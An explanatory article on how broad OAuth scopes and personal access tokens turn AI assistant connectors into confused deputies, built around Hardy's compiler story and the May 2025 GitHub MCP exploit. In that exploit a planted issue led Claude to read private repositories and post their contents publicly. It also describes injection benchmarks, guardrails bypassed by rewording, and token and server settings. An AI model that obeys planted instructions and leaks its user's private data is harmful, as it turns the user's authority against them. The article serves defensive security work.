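# How broad OAuth scopes and personal access tokens make AI assistant connectors confused deputies

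## How a connector comes to hold a user's authority

An AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT starts with no access to its user's mail, files or source code. It gets access through a connector, software that reads from or acts in an outside service such as Gmail, Google Drive or GitHub on the user's behalf. The connector usually proves it is authorized by sending an access token, a string of characters, with each request, and the service accepts the request if the token permits it. A token often permits much more than the task needs, and sometimes nearly everything the user could do.

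This matters more because assistants also read text their users didn't write, such as bug reports, incoming mail and shared documents, and any of these may contain instructions a stranger wrote for the assistant. An assistant that follows them uses its user's access on the stranger's behalf. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it has legitimate authority and someone who lacks that authority steers it.

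Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. In MCP's terms, the assistant is a client and the connector is a server, which offers the assistant tools for tasks such as searching issues, reading a message or creating a file. The model receives a description of each tool and writes a structured call. The application around the model carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which may use it to decide on its next step. In July 2026 the Claude directory listed more than 950 such servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

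### From the "connect" button to the tool call

OAuth lets a user give an assistant access to an account without sharing the password, because the assistant gets its own credential. People used to give third-party applications their passwords, and *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, ed., 2012) lists the problems this caused. The application had to store the password, it gained far too much access, and the user could shut it out only by changing the password, which shut out every other application too. In the standard's example, a printing service fetches a customer's photographs from a photo-sharing site without learning her password.

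Suppose a user presses "connect" beside the name of a mail service. With MCP, the assistant's application first finds out where to ask for permission. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that looks after the protocol, this takes two automatic look-ups. The application then sends the user's browser to the mail provider's authorization server, which issues tokens. The request includes an identifier for the application, an address to which the browser should return, a value that guards against forged replies, and the scopes the application wants. A scope is a named permission, such as reading all mail. Each service defines its own scopes, and each scope in a request adds further access.

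The authorization server checks who the user is and shows a consent screen, which should state the application's name, the scopes and how long the access will last. The OAuth standard leaves the user to judge whether the request makes sense for that application. One click of approval gives the connector its grant, the set of scopes it holds from then on.

If the user agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back to the application with an authorization code, which cannot itself be used to read mail. The application sends the code directly to the authorization server, proves its identity if it can keep a credential secret, and receives an access token. This exchange keeps the token out of the browser, where it might leak. Hardt recommends that a code expire within ten minutes, and the server must refuse any code it receives a second time.

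Along with the access token, the authorization server may issue a refresh token. The connector sends the access token to the mail service with every request, and that token may expire quickly (after an hour in the standard's example). It sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, which issues a new access token when the old one expires. When renewing, the connector can request fewer scopes than the user approved, but it can't add any. If it doesn't specify scopes, the new token carries all the original ones. Hourly expiry therefore limits the harm from a leaked access token, but it does little to limit the connector, which can keep renewing for as long as the refresh token stays valid.

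After that, every tool call carries the access token. In a sample request from mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28*, an unofficial guide to the current edition of the protocol, one header holds the token, another marks the request as a tool call, and a third names the tool, which in this case searches a list of issues. The token is a bearer token, and Jones and Hardt (2012) warn in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* that anyone who possesses such a token can use it without further proof. Their warning is about theft, but an attacker who can steer the assistant doesn't need to steal the token, because the connector will send it for them.

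Many connections skip this procedure. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), authorization is optional, and a server that runs on the user's own computer and exchanges messages with the assistant through standard input and output should take its credentials from its environment rather than follow the OAuth rules. In practice, this often means a personal access token. The user creates the token on the service's settings page and pastes it into a configuration file, which the connector reads when it starts.

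When creating a personal access token, the user chooses its permissions, often before knowing what the assistant will need to do, and choosing broad ones saves trouble later. There is no consent screen naming the connector, no authorization code and no hourly renewal. A classic GitHub token can't be limited to individual repositories, so its scopes apply to every repository the user can access. The token works for any program that can read the file where it is stored, until it expires or the user revokes it. OAuth at least makes the application request particular scopes under its own name, but it doesn't tie the token to a task either.

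The service checks a token in much the same way however it was created. Under the 2012 OAuth standard, the service must validate the token and confirm that it has not expired and that its scope covers the requested resource. Suppose a user asks what the landlord wrote last week, and the connector searches the mailbox. One of the messages it finds contains a sentence, planted by the sender, that makes the assistant search for password-reset emails. Both searches come from the same connector, with the same token and within the same scope, and the service allows both. The request has no field for the reason behind it. The service may not know which program is calling either, since the standard gives it no way to confirm that the client presenting a token is the client that received it.

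In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that a valid credential shows that the assistant may call the service, but not that the user authorized this particular action for this task. OAuth's designers could accept that gap because their typical client, like the printing service, had one job, and a permission to read photographs came close to describing it. An assistant's connector does a different job with each user request, so a permission granted in advance describes that job less closely.

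### Hardy's compiler

The same gap between holding authority and having a reason to use it appeared well before OAuth. The phrase "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's three-page paper *The Confused Deputy*, published in October 1988. In it, Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run it and name a file for optional debugging output. The staff had also altered the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. This required a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own home directory. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination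 for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a license to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, which were lost.

Hardy then looks for the code at fault and finds none. Refusing all file names in other directories would have blocked customers who had good reason to send output there. The programmers could not have singled out SYSX, because that name did not exist when they wrote the code, and somebody with rightful access to SYSX might want output there. Banning only BILL would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and someone would have had to amend the compiler whenever the directory gained a new one. The output code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the staff gave the compiler its license, a change made outside that code.

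Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its license. The compiler "serves two masters", in his words, and it had no way to mark whose authority a particular write relied on. The program had standing authority that was not tied to the request it was serving, so it could use a permission that the staff had meant for the statistics to write to a file the customer named.

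Tymshare first tried to fix the problem by adding a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", or declare which of its two authorities it was using. A request to open BILL on the customer's authority would then fail. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and programs held other kinds of authority besides access to files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a capability in its glossary as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object named in it. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for STAT, and each customer would give it another for the output file. The customer's capability would both identify the output file and authorize the compiler to write to it. A customer without a capability for BILL could not direct the compiler to write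 there.

An access token is a little like one of these tickets, but it covers a range of objects, perhaps a whole mailbox, and the model names the particular object separately, as an argument in the tool call. Hardy considered this split a sign of poor design in the compiler, which received the name of the file through one mechanism and the authority to write to it through another.

People usually first try a simpler remedy, the principle of least privilege, which also goes back to the 1975 paper. Saltzer and Schroeder held that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job," to limit the damage from an accident, error or attack. The Tymshare compiler needed to write to only one file in SYSX, STAT, but its license covered all of them. A license for STAT alone would have prevented it from overwriting the billing file.

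Even with least privilege, a customer could still have named STAT as the destination and wiped out the statistics, and Hardy reminds anyone who hopes to manage without capabilities that STAT needs protection too. Least privilege limits the damage a confused program can do but doesn't make the program harder to confuse. OAuth and MCP both recommend it. Hardt's standard says that an application should request the minimal scope necessary, and the draft rules of the Model Context Protocol say that a client should request only the scopes its intended operations need. Both use "should", which is weaker than "must" in internet standards.

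### Instructions that arrive as data

In an assistant, ordinary text can play the role that the file name played at Tymshare. Language models are useful largely because they follow instructions in plain language, but they cannot reliably separate the user's instructions from others they come across while working. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this, by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form that expects data. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the user's request and the text of a web page end up joined in a single sequence of tokens. (These tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes, not access tokens.) The injection is indirect when the attacker leaves the instructions in content that the assistant will read later, rather than typing them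 into the assistant.

Email is the clearest example, because anyone who knows the user's address can send text to the assistant. Willison imagines an attacker writing a friendly email to the assistant, claiming that its owner wants his password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted. If the assistant complies, the attacker can take over the owner's accounts.

Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone directly tricks a model into producing text that embarrasses its maker, such as a recipe for napalm. He insists on the difference because developers who think injection is a kind of jailbreaking tend to treat it as the model vendor's problem, even though the private data at risk belongs to the users of their own applications.

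Whether a given text works depends partly on chance, since the same model may follow it on one run and ignore it on the next. Companies sell filters that claim to catch about "95% of attacks", which Willison calls a failing grade by the standards of web security. If each attempt had an independent one-in-twenty chance of getting past the filter and taking effect, an attacker who posted twenty bug reports would have about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and one who posted fifty would have about a 92 per cent chance. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that stops one wording may well stop its near copies. But an attacker can also study the failures and write something different.

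According to Willison, data theft requires an assistant to have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out, a combination he calls the lethal trifecta. The information can leave through an email, a web request, an image that the application loads from an address the attacker chose, or a link that the user clicks. When researchers have reported such attacks on commercial products, vendors have usually responded by blocking the channel used to send the data out, so the assistant may still follow the injected instructions but can't send the data through that channel.

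That fix works only for the combination of tools the vendor considered. MCP encourages users to mix connectors from different sources, and a user who adds one that can post to the web may reopen a path for data to leave that someone else had closed. A single connector can also be enough. Willison observed in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that GitHub's official connector met all three conditions by itself in an attack that researchers demonstrated in May 2025.

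The three conditions apply to data theft, but some attackers have other aims. Deleting a folder or overwriting a file requires untrusted content and write permission, but not private data or a way to send data out. In Hardy's example, Tymshare lost its billing file even though the customer stole nothing from it.

Access also accumulates as the user adds services. Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* describes an assistant that reads performance figures from a cloud provider, queries a database, opens tickets and sends alerts to a chat channel. The assistant holds four long-lived credentials at once, and an attacker who takes control of it through an injection can use all four. Even if each credential were as narrow as its service allows, together they would still grant more access than any single account was meant to have. Hartman is arguing for a credential broker he designed,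 but the point about accumulation does not depend on that proposal.

### Where the comparison with the compiler holds

The parts of Hardy's story line up with those of an assistant fairly closely.

| At Tymshare | With an assistant |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The assistant and its connector |
| The home files license | The access token, with its grant |
| The operating system, which checks the license | The service, which checks the token |
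| The customer who runs the compiler | The user, who makes the request |
| The same customer, who supplies the name BILL | A stranger, whose text the assistant reads |
| The billing file | A private repository, mailbox or folder |

Surapani and colleagues accordingly class prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content borrows the user's authority. (The phrase has a narrower sense in MCP's own security documents, where it refers to a flaw in how certain proxy servers obtain consent.)

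The comparison is weakest when it comes to the attacker. At Tymshare, a customer with his own account and authority ran the compiler and entered the name of the billing file in a field the programmers had provided for file names. With an assistant, the user, not the attacker, makes the request, and the attacker's words arrive in the data that the assistant retrieves. Surapani and colleagues trace this to the double role of the tools. An inbox is both something the assistant needs permission to read and a source of hostile instructions.

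Because of this difference, Tymshare's repair does not work for assistants. The operating system could refuse when the compiler tried to use BILL with the customer's authority, because the customer had no right to BILL. When an assistant requests a private repository with its user's authority, the service cannot refuse on that ground, because the user is allowed to access the repository. The system has no lesser authority assigned to the attacker that the assistant could use instead. In an ordinary assistant, the tool call also does not record which of the sentences the model read caused it.

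An injection's chance of success and its reach depend on different things. An injection succeeds when the planted text gets the assistant to act on it, which depends on the model, any filters around it and the attacker's persistence. Its reach is all the operations and resources that the grant lets the connector use, whether or not the task needs them. That depends on the tokens and the service's checks, and clever wording alone does not enlarge it. For example, two users might run the same model and ask it to look through the same bug reports. One has given the connector a read-only token for a single public repository, and the other has pasted in a classic token for everything she can reach. A planted report will fool both assistants equally often, but it can get the attacker only already public GitHub files from the first user's connector, and every private repository the user has from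 the second.

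## The GitHub exploit of May 2025: one token, every repository

On 26 May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, published *GitHub MCP Exploited*. It demonstrates an attack in which an assistant used one GitHub token to copy private information into a public repository. Willison based his remark that GitHub's connector met all three conditions for data theft by itself on this demonstration. Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the connector, GitHub's official MCP server, is an open-source tool separate from GitHub's main platform and works on the user's own account.

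### From a planted issue to a public pull request

The researchers set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private ones that held personal projects and sensitive facts about the account's supposed owner. On GitHub, people report bugs and make suggestions by opening an "issue", and by default anyone with a GitHub account can open one on a public repository. The researchers posted an issue on the Pacman game that read like a well-meant suggestion to give its author more credit. They asked, in plain language and visible text, for information about the author and his other projects to be added to the readme, the page that introduces a repository.

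The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's Claude Desktop application, to look at the open issues in the public repository. Claude fetched them and followed the instructions in the planted one. It read the private repositories and opened a pull request, a proposal to change a repository's files, on the Pacman game. The proposed text included the names of private projects (one was called Jupiter Star), the owner's plan to move to South America, and his salary. The owner did not have to accept the proposal for this information to leak because, as heise points out, everyone can see a pull request on a public repository.

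Each step used a permission, and the user's request needed very few of them.

| Step | Permission used | Did looking at the open issues need it? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger posts an issue | The stranger's own right to post on a public repository | Not part of the request |
| The assistant reads the issues | Reading issues in the public repository | Yes |
| The assistant finds the user's other projects | Listing the account's repositories, private ones included | No |
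| The assistant reads those projects | Reading files in private repositories | No |
| The assistant opens a pull request | Writing to the public repository | No, though fixing an issue would |

Anyone can read the issues on a public repository, so the task did not require any private access. In some retellings, the user asks for more. In DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, for example, the developer asks the assistant to check the issues and fix them. This task requires write access to the public repository, but the assistant still has no reason to open the private ones.

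Invariant calls this pattern a toxic agent flow, in which an indirect prompt injection triggers a harmful sequence of tool calls. Unlike tool poisoning, an attack Invariant had described earlier, it doesn't require a compromised tool. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a taxonomy of injection attacks, classes the GitHub case as "on-topic" because the harmful calls belong to the same GitHub workflow that the user authorized, and as "task preserving" because the assistant makes them alongside the requested work. A monitor that checks whether an assistant has strayed from its subject or abandoned its task would therefore have little to detect.

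### Confirmation prompts and "Always Allow"

By default, Claude Desktop requires the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user had several chances to stop the attack. The best chance was probably the call that wrote the new text to the repository, just before the pull request, because it contained the private details. But Milanta and Beurer-Kellner say, without giving a figure, that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching individual actions. According to DevClass, confirmation fatigue is likely even among users who keep the prompts on, since prompts protect only those who check the details of the action every time.

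Standing approval of tools also protects poorly against this attack. The developer akhilesharora, whose page *Exfil through an approved tool* presents a small program for recording what agents do, notes that the user had approved every tool in the sequence. A list of permitted tool names would therefore have let the whole attack through. The same tool reads files from the Pacman game and the private projects, and only the repository named in the call changes. According to *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), GitHub's server required no confirmation for individual reads inside the repositories that the token covered.

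Vendors have since moved some of the checking from the user to software. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced the usual prompts in Claude Code, its programming assistant, with an automatic safety check by default. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attack. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then built an attack tailored to this target, which succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of runs.

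OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and get the user's approval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in simulated workplaces, the policy lowered the rate of data exfiltration by the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 14.1 to 8.8 per cent. It did not improve the rate for GPT-6 Astra, which was 4.3 per cent without the policy and 4.5 per cent with it. The tasks were difficult because of ambiguous instructions, similar resources and complex permissions, so they tested an agent's own mistakes more than its resistance to a determined attacker. The results still suggest that a model can disclose data without recognizing that it should ask the user first.

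### Whether GitHub could have fixed it

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner first announce a critical vulnerability in GitHub's server, but later explain that the server's code has no flaw. They attribute the problem to the architecture, which lets an agent read untrusted text while it has access to private data. They conclude that GitHub alone cannot fix this by patching the server.

The first part of this claim holds up well. The server received valid calls, forwarded them with a valid token and returned data the user had a right to see. DevClass describes everything in the attack as "working as designed", and heise likewise finds no bug behind it. As with Hardy's compiler, the code was correct but its permissions were too broad. akhilesharora reports that the attack has no entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and found no official reply from GitHub to a reproduction filed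 in August 2025.

GitHub cannot patch its server to make Claude ignore injected instructions, because it controls neither the model nor the application around it. But it does decide what text its server gives an assistant and how much a token can reach. The claim that GitHub could not fix the problem therefore conflates the injection with the leak. One proposal at the time was an optional filter that would show the assistant only contributions from people with write access to the repository, which would have kept the planted issue from Claude. DevClass considered the idea crude because it would also hide many useful reports from outsiders. GitHub has since added other restrictions to its server, and it already offered fine-grained tokens limited to chosen repositories.

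Later attacks on GitHub's own assistants help test the claim, because GitHub controls far more of the system in those cases. *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes one in which a malicious issue could make Copilot leak a privileged token when a user opened a Codespace, GitHub's online programming environment, from that issue. The article reports that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, patched the flaw, so a vendor can close a particular attack route when it controls both the assistant and the platform.

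Levi's *GitLost* (July 2026) describes a second case, an attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows, in which an agent responds automatically to events in a repository. A stranger's issue led the agent to fetch a file from a private repository and post it as a public comment. GitHub controlled the whole system and had guardrails against this, but Levi, who works for a company that sells agent security, got past them by varying the wording. The leak was possible only because someone had given the workflow read access to the organization's other repositories.

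Some proposed remedies would help against one of these attacks but not another. *GitInject* (2026), a study of agents in automated software pipelines, recommends letting only a repository's members and owners trigger the agent. This stops a stranger from triggering an agent through a comment, but it would not have prevented the attack in Invariant's demonstration, where the owner triggered the agent.

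Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that when researchers stole credentials from three coding agents through issues and pull requests, GitHub at first called the finding about Copilot a "previously identified architectural limitation". However, GitHub's published security plans include secrets with narrower scope and a firewall for outgoing traffic, both of which would limit the damage from a successful injection.

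Invariant's claim is therefore right about the injection but too strong about the leak. The company also had a commercial reason to say the fix belonged outside GitHub's server. In its post, Invariant recommends limiting the agent to the repositories it needs, but then calls token permissions too rigid and promotes two of its own products: Guardrails, which can restrict a session to one repository, and MCP-scan, which monitors tool calls. DevClass noted the promotion and added that such tools are not a complete fix. But Willison, who had nothing to sell here, also accepted Invariant's diagnosis, though he admitted that he did not know the best fix.

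### How well current models resist

Claude 4 Opus is now an old model, and Invariant showed that an attack could succeed but did not measure how often. Much of the best current evidence comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. It runs a public competition in partnership with British and American government institutes and the large AI developers, and it builds benchmarks from successful attacks.

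*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on an early round of a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, including some against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants planted text in places an attacker could plausibly control, such as code comments and pull request descriptions. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the assistant took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it.

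The strongest newer models resist prompt injection better. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. According to TechFeed, this test used 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra uses a different selection of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks. Gray Swan also publishes results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, whose newest model reports date from November 2026. It keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* give the tracker's figures for injection.

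| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI's system card |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI's system card |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan's tracker |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Gray Swan's tracker |
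| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan's tracker |

The two companies used different attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears twice, has different results. The figures of 2.0 and 8.5 per cent are therefore weak grounds for ranking Opus 5 above Astra. Comparisons within one test are safer, and they show very large differences between models. The last two models in the table have open weights, so anyone can download them and run them behind a connector.

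Opus 5's rate for a single attempt was 0.2 per cent. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra similarly withstood 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks. Those attacks came from GPT-Red, the automated attacker described in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). OpenAI also trains its models against it, so the Gray Swan result is better evidence of how Astra handles an unfamiliar attacker.

Attacks succeed more often when the attacker adapts to the target. Claude Opus 4.8 failed on 0.5 per cent of single attempts in the test that Schneier quotes. In a coding environment, against a Gray Swan tool that adjusts its attacks, the failure rate was 7.03 per cent, or 2.09 per cent with Anthropic's additional safeguards, according to VentureBeat. Opus 5 let through no attacks in 129 browser scenarios, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, but that result may not carry over to reading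 issues through a GitHub connector. PromptArmor claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks. It sells security products, so its claim warrants the same caution as Invariant's.

Other test conditions favour the attacker. Contestants in the Gray Swan competition could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in the world. They note that a real attacker would first have to discover details such as the identifier of a particular email. A broad token saves the attacker much of this work. Invariant's planted issue did not name any private repositories, because the assistant could list them all.

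### A small rate with a token for everything

Suppose an attacker posts the same issue on a thousand public repositories, and each owner's assistant reads it once. At a success rate of 0.2 per cent, the attacker can expect about two successes. This is an illustration, since real issues and assistants differ from those in the benchmark, but posting an issue takes almost no effort and the attacker does not need to reach any particular owner.

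Repeated attempts against one target also help attackers, though less than they would if each attempt were independent. On an older Gray Swan benchmark, attackers beat Claude Opus 4.5 on 4.7 per cent of single attempts, 33.6 per cent of the time within ten attempts, and 63 per cent within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Independent attempts would have succeeded about 38 per cent of the time within ten and 99 per cent within a hundred. Evidently, attacks succeed quickly in some situations but fail in others however they are varied.

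An attacker can also test injections in private. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes a publicly available GitHub assistant that gave detailed feedback in issue comments even when an injection failed. An attacker could use that feedback to refine the text on a personal repository before posting it on a valuable one. The average success rate of a first attempt is therefore a poor guide to the risk for the valuable repository's owner.

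A low success rate does not limit the damage when an attack succeeds. A user with forty private repositories and a 2 per cent risk will most likely lose nothing, but a single success can expose all forty, and deleting the pull request will not recover copies that others have made. Moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra cuts the measured risk by about two thirds on OpenAI's test, but a successful attack can still expose every repository.

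## Narrowing the GitHub credential: fine-grained tokens and server settings

A user can limit what a successful attack exposes by using a narrower credential or changing the server's settings. The settings are easier to change, but most of them don't affect what the token can access.

### Four credentials

GitHub's server accepts four kinds of credential. Two are classic and fine-grained personal access tokens, and the other two are tokens created when a user presses "connect" in an assistant application. According to the server's readme (GitHub, 2026), each application needs either an OAuth app or a GitHub App behind that button. The button looks much the same either way, but the two kinds of app produce tokens that can be narrowed to different degrees.

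| Credential | Who chooses the repositories | How finely permissions divide | When it expires | What an organization can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal access token | Nobody: it covers all the user can access | Broad scopes | When the user decides, or never | A ban on classic tokens |
| Fine-grained token | The user, among one owner's repositories | Separate permissions, mostly with read and write levels | When the user decides, or never if policy allows | Approval of each token, a maximum lifetime, or a ban |
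| OAuth app token | Nobody: it covers all the user can access | The same broad scopes, requested by the application | GitHub and the developer settle this, not the user | Which applications may reach its repositories |
| GitHub App token | Whoever installs the app | The same permissions as a fine-grained token, requested by the developer | GitHub and the developer settle this, not the user | Whether to install the app, and on which repositories |

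In October 2022, GitHub introduced fine-grained tokens, which can be limited to specific permissions and repositories, as GitHub Apps already could (GitHub, 2022). The user chooses both for a fine-grained token. With a GitHub App, the developer chooses which permissions to request, and the user can only limit the repositories or decline to install the app.

Expiry does little against a planted issue, whether the connector uses a personal access token or an OAuth token. GitHub removes personal access tokens that nobody has used for a year (*Managing your personal access tokens*), but a token in a working connector never goes unused that long.

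When an organization bans classic tokens, GitHub tells affected members to use a fine-grained token, a GitHub App or an OAuth app instead. An OAuth app with the same scope reaches the same repositories as the classic token did, so the ban narrows access only if the organization also controls which applications its members connect.

### Why the "repo" scope is so broad

Most work on private code with a classic token requires the "repo" scope, which GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* defines as full access to public and private repositories. It covers reading and writing code, as well as collaborators, invitations, deployment statuses and webhooks (automatic messages that a repository sends to other systems). It also lets the holder manage some organization resources, such as projects and team memberships. The token still can't exceed the user's own rights, and deleting a repository requires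 a separate scope.

GitHub offers narrower scopes, but they do little to restrict an assistant that needs to read code. Three cover commit statuses, deployment statuses and invitations, for applications that don't need to see code. Another, "public_repo", excludes private repositories but still allows writing to public ones. No scope gives an application read-only access to private code, as GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* confirms. An assistant that summarizes one private file therefore needs a scope that would let it rewrite every private file the user can edit. The user also can't limit a scope to a particular repository.

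The server's documentation leads people towards the "repo" scope even when they need less. The readme lists "repo" as the required scope for listing issues, although a classic token with no scopes can read public information. Its advice to grant only the necessary permissions gives "repo" as the first of three examples. GitHub would have required no scope for the task in Invariant's demonstration.

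Fine-grained tokens have separate permissions for issues, pull requests and file contents, which the "repo" scope grants together. The user can set each permission to read or write and choose which repositories the token covers. Every fine-grained token can also read all public repositories on GitHub, so an assistant with a token for one private repository can still come across a planted issue in somebody else's public project.

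### What the server's own settings change

The server sits between the assistant and GitHub, and its settings apply only to what passes through it. GitHub checks the token on every request, so a limit on the token applies to any program that holds it. Limiting the server's tools restricts what the assistant can do through this server. Limiting content keeps some text away from the model, which makes a prompt injection less likely but doesn't affect what a successful one can reach.

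The server groups its tools into toolsets. The default toolsets cover repositories, issues, pull requests, users and the user's own context, which is enough for every step of the May 2025 attack. In December 2025 GitHub added a setting that enables individual tools by name. GitHub presented it mainly as a way to save space in the model's context. Someone who only needs to read files and pull requests no longer has to load 27 tools, and loading between three and ten popular tools cuts the space they take by roughly 60 to 90 per cent. The setting also improves security, because an assistant without a tool for creating pull requests can't create one through the server. Read-only mode, which is older than this setting, removes all the tools that make changes, even those the user has requested by name.

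GitHub added scope filtering to the server in January 2026. According to GitHub, when the server starts with a classic token, it checks the token's scopes and hides tools that require scopes the token lacks. With a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool, and GitHub rejects calls the token doesn't permit. With an OAuth token, the hosted server can request more scopes during use. GitHub says filtering is meant to reduce clutter and prevent errors. It doesn't reduce the assistant's access, because it hides only tools that the token already lacked the scopes to use.

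Hiding a tool does not reduce the token's permissions. The server's repository tools include one that lists collaborators but none that adds them, yet a program holding a "repo" token could add a collaborator by calling GitHub directly, if the user has that right. The readme suggests storing the token in an environment variable, a named value that other programs on the computer may be able to read. A coding assistant that can run commands might read the token there, possibly because of instructions planted in an issue. Read-only mode would not stop the assistant from using the token to call GitHub directly, because the request would not pass through the server.

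Lockdown mode, also from December 2025, is close to the filter proposed after Invariant's demonstration. When the assistant requests an issue or pull request in a public repository, the server checks whether the person who opened it has push access, the right to change the code there, and returns an error if they don't. The server also removes comments and reviews by people without push access. It does not filter content in private repositories.

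The mode's effect on listing and searching issues is less clear. GitHub says in general terms that the mode shows only items from users with push access, but the readme's list of affected tools includes the one that reads a single issue and not the two that list and search issues. If either of those returned the text of an outsider's issue, any instructions planted in it would still reach the model. The tool for reading files isn't on the list either, so text that a maintainer accepted from an outsider would also reach the model.

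*Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026), published by the Japanese IT company Classmethod, describes an August 2026 test by one of the company's testers on a public repository where the tester was not a collaborator. The server returned an outsider's issue in full with lockdown mode off and an error with it on. But an issue whose author presumably did have push access produced the same error, because the tester's token lacked the access needed to look up either author's permissions. The test therefore shows only that the server withheld the text when it couldn't check the author's permissions, not that it can distinguish outsiders from insiders. Withholding the text is safer than returning it unchecked, but it makes the mode a poor fit for anyone reading other people's projects.

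The December release also began removing hidden text by default, such as invisible characters and instructions in parts of a code block that GitHub doesn't display. This would not have affected Invariant's issue, which was written in plain, visible English.

According to GitHub (2025), the hosted server has also scanned the inputs of tool calls in public repositories for exposed secrets since August 2025, and it blocks any call that contains one unless the user bypasses the block. The scan looks for credentials such as tokens and keys, so it would have let through the personal details and project names in Invariant's demonstration.

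### One public repository and twelve private ones

Suppose an account has one public repository and twelve private ones. The user asks the assistant to look at the open issues in the public repository, one of which is Invariant's planted issue. To compare the controls, assume that the assistant obeys any planted text it reads, has no other connectors and can't run commands. Where the table gives only a server setting, the token is a classic token with the "repo" scope.

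| Control | What the attacker can still reach | Ordinary work the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Classic token with "repo", default tools | Reading and writing in all thirteen repositories, including a public place to post what it finds | None |
| Scope filtering | The same | None |
| Classic token with "public_repo" | Writing to the public repository | All work in the private repositories |
| Fine-grained token, public repository, read-only | Only what is already public | All changes, and all work in the private repositories |
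| Fine-grained token, public repository, write access to contents and pull requests | Changing the public code, and opening, approving or merging pull requests there | All work in the private repositories |
| Fine-grained token, all thirteen repositories, read-only | Reading all thirteen, with nowhere on GitHub to post the results | All changes |
| Only the tools for listing and reading issues | Issues in any private repository whose name the assistant knows, with nowhere to post them | Reading code, and all changes |
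| Read-only mode | Reading all thirteen, with nowhere on GitHub to post the results | All changes |
| Lockdown mode | Nothing if the server withholds the issue, and all thirteen if it doesn't | Bug reports from outsiders |

An OAuth app with the "repo" scope behaves like the classic token in the first row. A GitHub App installed only on the public repository behaves like a fine-grained token for that repository with the same permissions. A fine-grained token still allows the original attack if the user selects all thirteen repositories and grants write access.

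Read-only mode and a read-only token for all thirteen repositories give the same result in the table, but only because of the table's assumptions. If the assistant can run commands, it can still write to GitHub using the classic token behind read-only mode, but not using the fine-grained token. If the assistant also has a mail connector, neither option prevents a leak.

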